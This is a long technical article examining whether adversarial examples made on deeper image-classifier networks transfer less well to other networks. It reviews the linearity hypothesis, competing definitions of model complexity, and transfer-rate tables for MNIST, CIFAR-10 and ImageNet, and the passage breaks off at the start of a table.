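# Network depth, model complexity and the transfer of adversarial examples

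## Adversarial examples, transfer between models, and the meanings of model complexity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, programs (now usually neural networks) that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which a network called GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. After the researchers changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the network labelled the photograph a gibbon with high confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

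An adversarial example made on one network often misleads others, even when they have a different design or were trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer. Because of it, a company that keeps its model secret may still face adversarial examples made on another model. Transfer is also a scientific puzzle, because two networks would be unlikely to share mistakes if each network's mistakes were accidents of its own training.

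Adversarial examples from some networks transfer much better than those from others. Several experiments found that examples from deep networks, in which an input passes through many layers of computation, transfer less often than examples from shallow ones. One explanation is that simpler models, whose output changes almost in proportion to their input, give wrong answers across a broader region of altered inputs, which other models are more likely to share. But "simpler" has at least six meanings in this literature, and a network can be simple in one sense and complex in another.

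### Attacks under a size limit

Let x be an input, written as a list of n numbers, and let y be its correct label. Suppose a model f answers correctly, so that f(x) = y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for f if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks. The double bars stand for the size of the alteration, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on it. Many experiments use the max norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. Others limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. The definition needs some limit because otherwise one could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the model's new answer would be correct.

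The limit is a crude substitute for a human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing, so a reasonable ε depends on the data. MNIST images are handwritten digits, 28 pixels square and nearly pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues could change every pixel's value by a quarter of its range and leave the digits legible. For photographs, Wang and colleagues allow 16/255, or about 6% of the range.

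To find a suitable x′, researchers use the model's loss, J(x, y), a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. After training has adjusted the model's weights to lower the loss, an attack keeps those weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. The attack uses the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), a list of n numbers giving the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value.

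The one-step attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so a pixel with a tiny effect moves as far as a pixel with a large one. If the loss is a straight slope, this is the most damaging move that the max norm allows. On a curved loss surface the slope may change before the step is over. An iterative attack copes with that by taking T small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient at each one:

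x₀ = x, and then xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

Here Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Papers call versions of this procedure I-FGSM, IGSM or PGD. With T = 1 and α = ε, it is the same as the one-step attack. The extra steps make the attack much more effective against the model that supplies the gradient. In tests on 1,000 photographs, Wang and colleagues made ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, misclassify 49.2% with one step and 99.6% with ten.

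### Source models, target models and the transfer rate

The source model is the model on which researchers make the adversarial example. The target model is a different model on which they then try it. (Many papers call the two the surrogate and the victim.) The transfer rate is the share of examples that the target misclassifies:

transfer rate = (number of examples x′ with f_target(x′) ≠ y) ÷ (number of examples tried).

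The fraction depends on several choices, beginning with which images to count. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept only images that every model under study classified correctly. Without such a filter, a weak target model inflates the transfer rate. LeNet, a small network in the same study, correctly labels only 76.9% of the unaltered test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The other 23% or so would count as successful transfers without any perturbation.

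The transfer rate also depends on which model the examples are made from and which model they are tested on. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way and a second, larger one partly on adversarial examples. The second network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made from the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made from the second.

Transfer also depends on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the ten-step attack almost always succeeded on ResNet-50, its source, but misled VGG-16, which has a different design, only 36.5% of the time. The single-step attack was much weaker on the source but misled VGG-16 54.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for most of their pairs of networks. Transfer also depends on whether an attack stops as soon as the source errs or continues to the size limit. *Why Do Adversarial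 Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) used the full limit because examples that the source misclassifies with high confidence tend to transfer better. So a comparison between a deep source and a shallow one means little unless it uses the same attack and size limit for both.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong label that the researcher chose beforehand, f(x′) = y_target. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, report that untargeted examples transfer better. This is to be expected, because a targeted example transfers only if the second model also outputs the target label.

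### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks misclassify adversarial examples because the networks behave too much like linear models. Earlier researchers had attributed these errors to the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting to the training data.

Take a linear model that distinguishes sevens from threes, with one weight wᵢ for each of n pixels. Its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and it answers "seven" if the score is positive and "three" if it is negative. A perturbation η changes the score to w·x + w·η. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest rise comes from moving each pixel up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, which is to say η = ε · sign(w). Every pixel then adds ε|wᵢ|, and the score moves by

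w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If the average weight is 0.1 and each pixel moves by 0.1, the score moves by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84, although each pixel contributes only 0.01 on average. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. In a model that converts scores to probabilities by the usual logistic formula, that is enough to take an image from a score of +3.92, or 98% confidence in "seven", to −3.92, or 98% confidence in "three".

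Random noise of the same size has very little effect. Suppose every weight has size 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random. The 784 contributions of plus or minus 0.01 mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. The signed perturbation produces a shift 28 times as large because all its contributions have the same sign. This advantage grows with the number of pixels.

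Experiments on linear models support this. A logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on threes and sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after the one-step attack with ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but common designs contain many linear parts. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. Designers favour such parts because they make training easier. Where the linear pieces are large compared with ε, the arithmetic above should roughly apply. On a maxout network, which is also piecewise linear, the same one-step attack caused errors on 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response weakens with distance from a stored point, misclassified 55.4% of perturbed digits, but its average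 confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

The hypothesis could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. For a linear model, the exact perturbation η hardly matters as long as its dot product with the gradient is large enough. Adversarial inputs therefore fill broad, connected regions instead of scattered pockets, and an input in such a region for one model has a fair chance of being in one for another. Goodfellow and colleagues also supposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier fitted to the same data, so that similar perturbations mislead them in similar ways.

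Demontis and colleagues later put the geometry into a formula. Take a step of Euclidean length ε along the source's input gradient. If the target's loss is close to linear over that step, it rises by

ε · ‖∇ₓJ_target‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the input gradients of source and target. The cosine is called gradient alignment. It equals 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, in which case the step has no first-order effect on the target.

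To test the supposed resemblance, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model for several classes) and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The RBF network matched the maxout network's wrong label in 54.3% of the cases where those two both erred. A shared linear component would produce this pattern, though Goodfellow and colleagues granted that it does not explain every shared mistake. The hypothesis remains disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more nonlinearity along the direction of a one-step attack than along random directions, and Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, noted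 that there was still little evidence from large networks.

### Six meanings of model complexity

The linearity hypothesis, as first stated, does not predict whether adversarial examples transfer better from deep networks or shallow ones. It does so only if one also assumes that deeper networks are more complex and that greater complexity means less linearity. Papers on transfer use "complexity" to mean depth, parameter count, weak regularisation, large input gradients, high loss variance or high curvature.

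*Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of model complexity. Expressive capacity is how complicated a function an architecture could represent under any setting of its weights, while effective complexity is how complicated a function one trained model does represent. The paper gives the example of f(x) = ax² + bx + c, which can express parabolas but is the straight line x + 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1.

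Depth and parameter count (the number of adjustable weights) describe a network's capacity. Both are easy to read off a design, but they limit the complexity of the trained network without determining it. A deeper network can represent everything that a shallower one of the same width can, since the additional layers can copy their input, but training may not use the extra capacity. Hu and colleagues consider parameter count of very limited use for deep networks, which often have far more parameters than they need. Wu and colleagues nonetheless use it as a rough measure of capacity when they compare source models.

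Regularisation is any pressure towards simpler functions during training. Weight decay, a common form, penalises large weights. Demontis and colleagues define complexity as the capacity of a learning algorithm to fit its training data. They train two versions of a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each, a "high-complexity" version with weight decay set to 0 and a "low-complexity" version with it set to 0.01. Both versions have the same depth and parameter count.

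Input gradients, loss variance and curvature describe the function that comes out of training. The size of the input gradient, ‖∇ₓJ‖, measures how steeply the loss rises in the worst direction. Loss variance measures how much the loss at a fixed input would differ if one retrained the model on fresh samples of the same kind of data:

V(x, y) = E[J(x, y)²] − (E[J(x, y)])²,

where E averages over the training samples. High variance in a source is a reason to doubt its examples, because a peak of the loss that an attack finds may exist only in that one trained copy. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient size or loss variance across different learning algorithms. If a linear classifier has larger input gradients than a neural network, it does not follow that the linear classifier is easier to mislead.

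Curvature measures how quickly the gradient itself changes as the input moves, which makes it the nearest of the six to the linearity hypothesis. The usual measure is the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is zero everywhere only for a linear function. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, object that this number also grows when one merely multiplies the function by a constant. They divide it by the size of the gradient:

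normalised curvature = ‖∇²J‖ ÷ ‖∇J‖,

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A steep but straight slope then counts as linear, as it should.

A toy case shows how much the meanings of model complexity can differ. The input is a single number x, and a network answers "yes" when its output is positive. The deep network has ten layers, each of which multiplies its input by 0.9 and then applies tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens large values. We can suppose that strong weight decay kept its weights small. The shallow network is the single layer tanh(5x), whose weight was not kept small. Both networks answer "yes" for exactly the positive values of x, so they have the same accuracy on any test. For positive x, we define the loss as the negative of the output, and we compare the two networks at x = 0.2.

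| Meaning of complexity | Deep, strongly regularised | Shallow, unregularised | More complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 layers | 1 layer | Deep |
| Parameter count | 10 | 1 | Deep |
| Weak regularisation | Strong weight decay | None | Shallow |
| Size of input gradient | 0.30 | 2.1 | Shallow |
| Normalised curvature | 1.4 | 7.6 | Shallow |
| Loss variance | Requires retraining | Requires retraining | Unknown |

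The deep network bends less because the curvature each layer adds is weighted by the slopes of the layers before it. Srinivas and colleagues derive a general bound of this form. When the slopes are below one, later layers add less and less curvature, so ten gentle layers can bend less than one steep layer.

Gradient size and curvature can also rank the two networks differently. Multiplying the deep network's output by ten raises its input gradient to 3.0, above the shallow network's 2.1, but leaves its answers and its normalised curvature of 1.4 unchanged.

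Researchers have not settled on one measure of model complexity. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, argue that measures based on how much the output changes when the input changes cannot reliably distinguish a complex model from a simple one with large outputs. For functions of one variable, they propose a definition based on the order of the highest derivative and its size relative to the other derivatives.

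The effect of complexity also depends on whether the source or the target model is complex. In Demontis and colleagues' analysis, large input gradients in the target make it more vulnerable to transferred examples, and high loss variance in the source makes its examples less likely to transfer. The claim that complex models transfer badly is about the examples made on them, so it can hold even if complex models are easy targets.

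### The explanation as four claims

The proposed explanation connects depth to transfer by way of linearity. It consists of four claims:

1. Examples from deeper source models transfer less often.
2. Deeper models are less linear near the data.
3. Less linear models have narrower adversarial regions, meaning that fewer of the small changes to an input alter the model's answer.
4. Narrower adversarial regions overlap less with those of other models.

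Claim 1 began as an observation by Wu and colleagues, who ran tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They wrote that "adversarial examples generated from deeper model appear less transferable", and added that they could not fully explain it. The closest they come to claim 2 is a hypothesis that the source model's gradient fluctuates from point to point, which makes the resulting perturbation less effective on other models. Claim 3 is the converse of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that linear behaviour produces broad adversarial regions. Claim 4 follows Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, who reasoned in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the adversarial subspaces of two models are more likely to intersect significantly the more dimensions they have. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still relies on that reasoning.

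The four claims together have consequences that claim 1 alone does not. If linearity is what matters, making a source model more linear at the same depth should raise its transfer rate, at least if its accuracy does not fall. Adding layers without making the source less linear should leave the rate roughly unchanged. If claim 2, 3 or 4 is false, claim 1 may still be true, but it will need another explanation. Several are possible because networks that differ in depth usually also differ in parameter count, and may differ in gradient size, loss variance and accuracy.

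## Transfer measured at different depths: digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Two of the four researchers who first reported the effect of depth in 2018 later revised their paper as *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu and Zhu, 2020). The revision kept the main experiments but summarised them differently. Wu and colleagues' 2018 list of findings compares "large" source models with "small" ones, while the 2020 list compares "deep" ones with "shallow" ones. In most of these tests the deeper networks are also larger, so the same results can support either description.

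### Digits and small colour images

The most orderly results come from MNIST. Wu and Zhu trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, with zero, two, four or eight hidden layers of 500 units each. A network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier. They made one-step examples on each network, moving every pixel by up to 40 of the 255 grey levels, and tried them on the other three. The transfer rates, in per cent, were:

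| Source | Target: 0 hidden layers | Target: 2 | Target: 4 | Target: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hidden layers | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

In every column, where the target is fixed, the transfer rate falls as the source gets deeper. Along each row, where only the target changes, the rates differ by less than five percentage points. These results count against the rival explanation that examples transfer best between networks of similar depth. If that were right, examples from the linear source should have transferred worst to the eight-layer target, but they transferred slightly better to it than to any other target.

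However, the choice of attack favours the linear source. A one-step attack works well when the loss is nearly linear, but a deep network's gradient may change direction long before a pixel has moved 40 grey levels. The digit experiment did not include an iterative attack.

Wu and colleagues state that all their MNIST networks fitted the training set perfectly and scored above 98% on test images. A linear classifier normally gets only about 92% of MNIST test digits right, so this can hardly be true of their network with no hidden layers. Excluding that network as a source does not change the order of the other three.

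On CIFAR-10, the sources were residual networks (ResNets) with 20, 44 and 56 layers. A ResNet adds the input of each small block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The target for all three was a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. One-step adversarial examples, with changes limited to 10 grey levels, misled the DenseNet 71.6% of the time when they came from ResNet-20, 65.8% from ResNet-44 and 40.3% from ResNet-56.

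The last of these figures looks odd beside the others. Going from 44 to 56 layers lowered the success rate against the DenseNet by 25.5 points, but ResNet-56 examples fooled ResNet-20 slightly more often than ResNet-44 examples did (66.2% versus 65.4%). ResNet-56 examples also fooled ResNet-44 62.9% of the time. Because the drop appears against the DenseNet but not ResNet-20, it seems more likely to reflect something peculiar to that pair of trained networks than a general effect of depth. Wu and colleagues mentioned the ResNet-20 result as a counterexample in 2018, but the 2020 text omits the remark.

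A shallow network can also be a poor source of transferable adversarial examples. Examples made on LeNet, by far the least accurate of the CIFAR-10 networks, misled ResNet-20 only 29.0% of the time with one step and 30.8% with five. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LeNet's low accuracy. They argue that accurate models all approximate the true division between the classes, so their decision boundaries (the surfaces in input space where the answer changes) should be similar, while an inaccurate model's boundaries lie elsewhere. They therefore limit their claim about size to models with good test performance.

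### Six networks on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Wu and Zhu took ready-trained networks from three families: ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image). The number in a network's name is its count of layers. They used 5,000 photographs and a limit of 15 grey levels. An iterative attack of five steps gave these transfer rates, in per cent:

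| Source | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2 | – | 41.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| VGG-13 | 26.8 | 10.8 | – | 90.7 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| VGG-16 | 26.1 | 11.1 | 91.1 | – | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 57.8 | – | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 | – |

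The one-step attack gave lower rates for most pairs:

| Source | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 36.9 | 51.8 | 45.1 | 41.1 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 48.5 | – | 38.9 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| VGG-13 | 35.5 | 14.8 | – | 58.8 | 19.1 | 13.8 |
| VGG-16 | 35.2 | 15.6 | 61.9 | – | 21.1 | 15.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.3 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 41.0 | – | 38.5 |
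| DenseNet-161 | 45.7 | 33.8 | 48.6 | 41.3 | 43.4 | – |

The comparison between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 best supports the depth claim. With one step, ResNet-18 was the better source against all four networks outside its family. With five steps, it was still much better against VGG-13 (58.0% to 41.6%), but its lead shrank to about two points against DenseNet-121, and ResNet-101 was better against DenseNet-161 (43.2% to 35.8%).

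Further runs add ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and VGG-19 as sources, with 100 small steps in both versions of the paper and with one step in the 2018 version only. Counting the targets outside the family on which the shallower source did better gives this picture:

| Sources compared | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
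| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| VGG-13 and VGG-16 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| VGG-13 and VGG-19 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Among VGG networks, adversarial examples usually transferred better from the deeper source. This is weak evidence that depth helps, because the margins are mostly one to five points and the networks differ by only three or six layers, but it does not support the claim that depth hurts. On ImageNet, deeper sources transferred worse mainly among ResNets, and this pattern was more regular under the one-step attack.

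Depth predicts transfer even less well across model families. Under the five-step attack, adversarial examples made on VGG-13, the shallowest of the six models, fooled ResNet-101 only 10.8% of the time, while those made on DenseNet-121 fooled it 50.7% of the time.

Wu and Zhu also plotted a larger set of source models, including the older AlexNet and the compact SqueezeNet, by test error and parameter count. They attacked VGG-19 and ResNet-152, leaving out sources from the target's own family. The sources whose adversarial examples transferred best had both low error and few parameters. Transfer rates for iterative attacks on ResNet-152 ranged from 7.6% to 51.4%, depending on the source. Wu and Zhu base their statement about deeper models on this plot, although its vertical axis shows parameter count rather than depth.

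Depth and parameter count can rank networks differently. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers but only about 8 million parameters, while VGG-16 has 16 layers and 138 million parameters. In this experiment, parameter count matches their order as sources better than depth, which reverses it. Parameter count would also fit the results within the VGG family, where going from 16 to 19 layers adds only 4% more parameters.

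Deeper ResNets are usually more accurate on ImageNet, and the plot suggests that accuracy helps a source model. If so, ResNet-101 had an advantage over ResNet-18 and still lost most of the comparisons. The extra layers, or the extra parameters that came with them, could therefore reduce transfer by more than the table shows.

### VGG networks as the best sources

A larger comparison from the same year, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), reached nearly the opposite result about VGG. It tested 18 ImageNet models from seven families, using each as a source against the other 17. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources under every attack, for both targeted and untargeted examples. Examples from most other models transferred well only within their own family. The later *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found no such dominant source when the targets were commercial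 cloud services.

 

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) draws that contrast explicitly, and it is one reason for caution about the VGG result. Another is that the result links better transfer to low complexity if complexity means depth, but to high complexity if it means parameter count. The VGG networks, with 16 and 19 layers, were among the shallowest of the 18, but they had the most parameters, at 138 and 144 million. Su and colleagues suggest that the other networks developed from VGG's plain convolutional design and so share its weaknesses. If so, adversarial examples made on VGG transfer well because of what it shares with the target networks, and its small number of layers may be incidental.

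Batch normalisation may partly explain why VGG came out best in one study and worst in the other. This step rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of images. Wu and Zhu used VGG networks with batch normalisation, which the original 2014 design lacked. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, compared source networks with and without it. Under an iterative attack, examples made on VGG-19 with batch normalisation misled DenseNet-121 49.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for VGG-19 without it. For ResNet-50 as the source, the figures were 80.1% and 94.3%. Depth was the same in each comparison, yet the differences are as large as most of those between shallow and deep ResNets.

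Batch normalisation cannot fully explain the different results, because VGG-19 without it was still a worse source against DenseNet-121 than ResNet-50 with it. Su and colleagues also used a larger attack limit in their main iterative test, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times what Wu and Zhu allowed. They saw the same advantage for VGG at limits of 0.1 and 0.2, which are still larger than Wu and Zhu's.

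Benz and colleagues also tested something close to the explanation's second claim, that deeper models are less linear near the data. They measured the cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a slightly altered copy, which is 1 where the loss is linear. Adding layers lowered this cosine, as the explanation requires, but only slightly, and batch normalisation lowered it much more.

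### The argument from asymmetry

Transfer rates often change when source and target swap places. Under the five-step attack, examples from DenseNet-121 misled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while examples from VGG-13 misled DenseNet-121 15.9% of the time. Su and colleagues found a similar gap, with examples transferring well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but poorly from Inception-v2 to VGG.

Wu and Zhu use this against researchers who had explained transfer by the similarity of two models' input gradients or decision boundaries. Any measure of similarity s between models A and B is symmetric:

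s(A, B) = s(B, A).

If the transfer rate depended only on the similarity s, the rate from A to B would equal the rate from B to A. The two rates differ, so something besides similarity must affect transfer.

The argument is valid, but it does not show that the missing factor lies in the source model. In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, gradient alignment is the same in both directions, but the size of the input gradient depends on which model is the target. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer more easily in one direction than the other, even between two models with perfectly aligned gradients. VGG-13 does seem to be an easy target, since it misclassified between 41.6% and 58.7% of the five-step examples from the four networks outside its family. Isolating the source's effect requires a fixed target, as in the comparison of VGG-13 and DenseNet-121 as sources against ResNet-101.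 The 40-point gap there must come from the source or from how well it matches that target.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) defends the view that decision boundaries explain transfer. An altered image x′ transfers if the target has a boundary between x and x′, and nothing else about the target matters. Swapping the source and target models produces different altered images, so the transfer rates may differ even though neither model's boundaries change. This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of transfer. It shows that asymmetric transfer rates are compatible with the boundary explanation, but it doesn't identify which sources will have high transfer rates.

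Transfer still depends heavily on how similar the networks are. Under the iterative attack, adversarial examples made on one of the two VGG networks fooled the other about 91% of the time, far more often than examples from either fooled any other network. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses transfer to measure similarity. It averages the rates in the two directions, which makes the score symmetric but discards the difference between directions that Wu and Zhu noticed. Across 69 ImageNet models of similar accuracy, the broad type of architecture affected the score most.

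Attempts to predict transfer from the similarity between networks have had mixed success. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) measured how similar pairs of networks were in their internal responses to the same images. Networks with very different numbers of layers tended to be less similar, so depth could affect transfer partly through similarity. That might explain why ResNet-101 gained on ResNet-18 when the target was a deep DenseNet. A decision tree predicted transfer with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but the results varied across subsets of the data. The kind of similarity that matters may also depend on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer under one attack depended most on whether two detectors had exactly the same network design, while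 under another it was more closely associated with shared pretraining and training data.

### What changes along with depth

None of Wu and Zhu's experiments varies depth alone. In the digit networks, each additional hidden layer adds about 250,000 parameters. The linear network has 7,850 parameters, the one with two hidden layers has about 648,000, and the one with eight has about 2.15 million. Deeper networks could be made narrower to keep the parameter count constant and isolate the effect of depth, but the experiment kept the width at 500. The two DenseNets differ in width as well as depth.

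A second difficulty is that the tables leave out how often each attack succeeded on its own source. This matters because the transfer rate counts all the altered images, including any that the source still classifies correctly. Suppose that 60% of the images that fool the source also fool the target, and that 10% of the others do. If the attack fools a shallow source 90% of the time, the transfer rate is

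0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%.

If it fools a deep source only 45% of the time, the rate is

0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 10% = 32.5%.

The deep source would look much worse even though its successful examples transfer just as well. These numbers are invented, but one-step attacks do have this problem because they often fail to fool their own source model. Both of the small-data depth comparisons use only one-step attacks. Iterative attacks nearly always fool their source, so the ImageNet results under those attacks are more reliable, and they show a less regular effect of depth. Su and colleagues do report success on the source alongside the transfer rates.

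### One trained copy per depth

The experiments also compare only one trained network at each depth. Training starts from random weights set by a seed, so changing the seed produces a different network from the same design and data. A difference between ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 might therefore come from their seeds rather than their depths.

Katzir and Elovici measured how much the source model's random seed affects transfer. They trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, then used two as sources and 100 as targets. With each source, they made 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 images, matching the attack settings so that every example from one source had a counterpart from the other. They then checked whether both examples in each pair had the same outcome on each target.

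The outcomes agreed 80% of the time for untargeted examples and 82% for targeted ones, but much of that agreement came from cases where both outcomes were failures. When Katzir and Elovici excluded the examples that had fooled no target, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted examples and 14% for targeted ones. So even with the same design, data and depth, a new seed largely changes which examples transfer.

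Their attack probably exaggerates the effect. It searches along the source's decision boundary and leaves the altered images very close to it, so another copy with a slightly different boundary can classify them correctly. Wu and Zhu's attacks keep moving towards the size limit. Hwang and colleagues used a 50-step attack and found much higher transfer between copies of one architecture. Their scores, which are logarithms of a percentage, convert to about 69% for copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds, compared with about 15% for a typical pair among the 69 architectures.

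Agreement on single examples is also a stricter test than agreement on averages, because two sources could each mislead a target on 40% of images with little overlap between the two sets. The seed result therefore does not overturn the 30-point gap between the linear and eight-layer digit networks, particularly as the rates fall at each depth in between. It does make differences of one or two points, such as those between the VGG networks, unsafe to interpret. Using 5,000 images reduces the error from the choice of images to about 0.7 points for a rate near 50%, but it does not reduce the error from the choice of seed.

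Variation between seeds could partly explain why some sources transfer badly. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) made examples against several sets of weights for one architecture, sampled during training, instead of one set. With the same amount of computation, transfer to separately trained networks of that architecture rose by between 1.6 and 82 percentage points, depending on the data and the attack. An attack on a single network therefore seems to rely partly on features specific to that copy. If deeper networks differ more from one seed to the next, their examples would transfer less well for that reason alone, whatever the width of their adversarial regions. Testing this would require training several networks at each depth and comparing the spread within depths with the difference between them.

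## Counting the directions in which a model can be fooled

According to the proposed explanation, less linear models have narrower adversarial regions, and narrow regions overlap less with those of other models. Testing this requires some measure of width. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, so its adversarial region lies in a 784-dimensional space, and nobody can map it in full. Tramèr and colleagues instead counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which a step of fixed length makes a model err. An input with more of these directions has a higher-dimensional adversarial subspace.

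### Deriving the count

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at an image x, and let r be a perturbation. If the loss is close to linear near x, adding r raises it by about g·r. Suppose the model makes an error once the loss has risen by γ. The task is to find as many mutually perpendicular perturbations r₁, …, r_k as possible, each with length at most ε and g·rᵢ ≥ γ.

Pythagoras's theorem limits how many there can be. Let uᵢ be the direction of rᵢ, scaled to length 1. Since rᵢ is no longer than ε, g·uᵢ must be at least γ/ε. The squared components of g along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length, so

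k · (γ/ε)² ≤ (g·u₁)² + … + (g·u_k)² ≤ ‖g‖².

Rearranging gives k ≤ (ε‖g‖/γ)². As k is a whole number and cannot exceed the number of pixels n, the largest possible count is

k = min(⌊(ε‖g‖/γ)²⌋, n),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. One can always reach this limit by rotating k perpendicular axes until the gradient makes the same angle with all of them, as the diagonal of a cube does with the three edges it meets. The cosine of that angle is 1/√k, so each step of length ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖/√k, which is at least γ.

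With ε = 5, ‖g‖ = 1 and γ = 1, the count is 25. Each of the 25 steps lies about 78 degrees from the gradient and raises the loss by 5 × 1 × 1/5 = 1, just enough to reach γ. Doubling ‖g‖ would raise the count to 100, and halving ε would lower it to 6.

The 2017 paper inverts the ratio when it applies this result, giving ε‖g‖/γ instead of γ/(ε‖g‖). Its summary in words repeats the error by saying that the count rises with γ and falls with ε. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) give the correct bound in a follow-up, *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They also point out that "cone" is a better word than "subspace", because the unaltered image is not adversarial.

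In the linear approximation, the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance γ/‖g‖ from the input. If that distance is 1, a step of length 5 can reach the boundary in 25 mutually perpendicular directions. In general, the formula's count is the square of the ratio of the step length to the distance.

In practice γ is unknown, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values, ran the resulting perturbations through the network and kept the value that produced the most errors. Their reported counts therefore include only perturbations that fooled the network.

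### Counts for digits and malware

The main experiment used two fully connected digit networks. The target had four hidden layers of 300 units, and the source was a two-layer version of the same design. Each perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 18% of its range. A second experiment used two convolutional networks. These are the average results per image:

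| Networks and search method | Transfer rate of a single example | Directions found on the source | Directions that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
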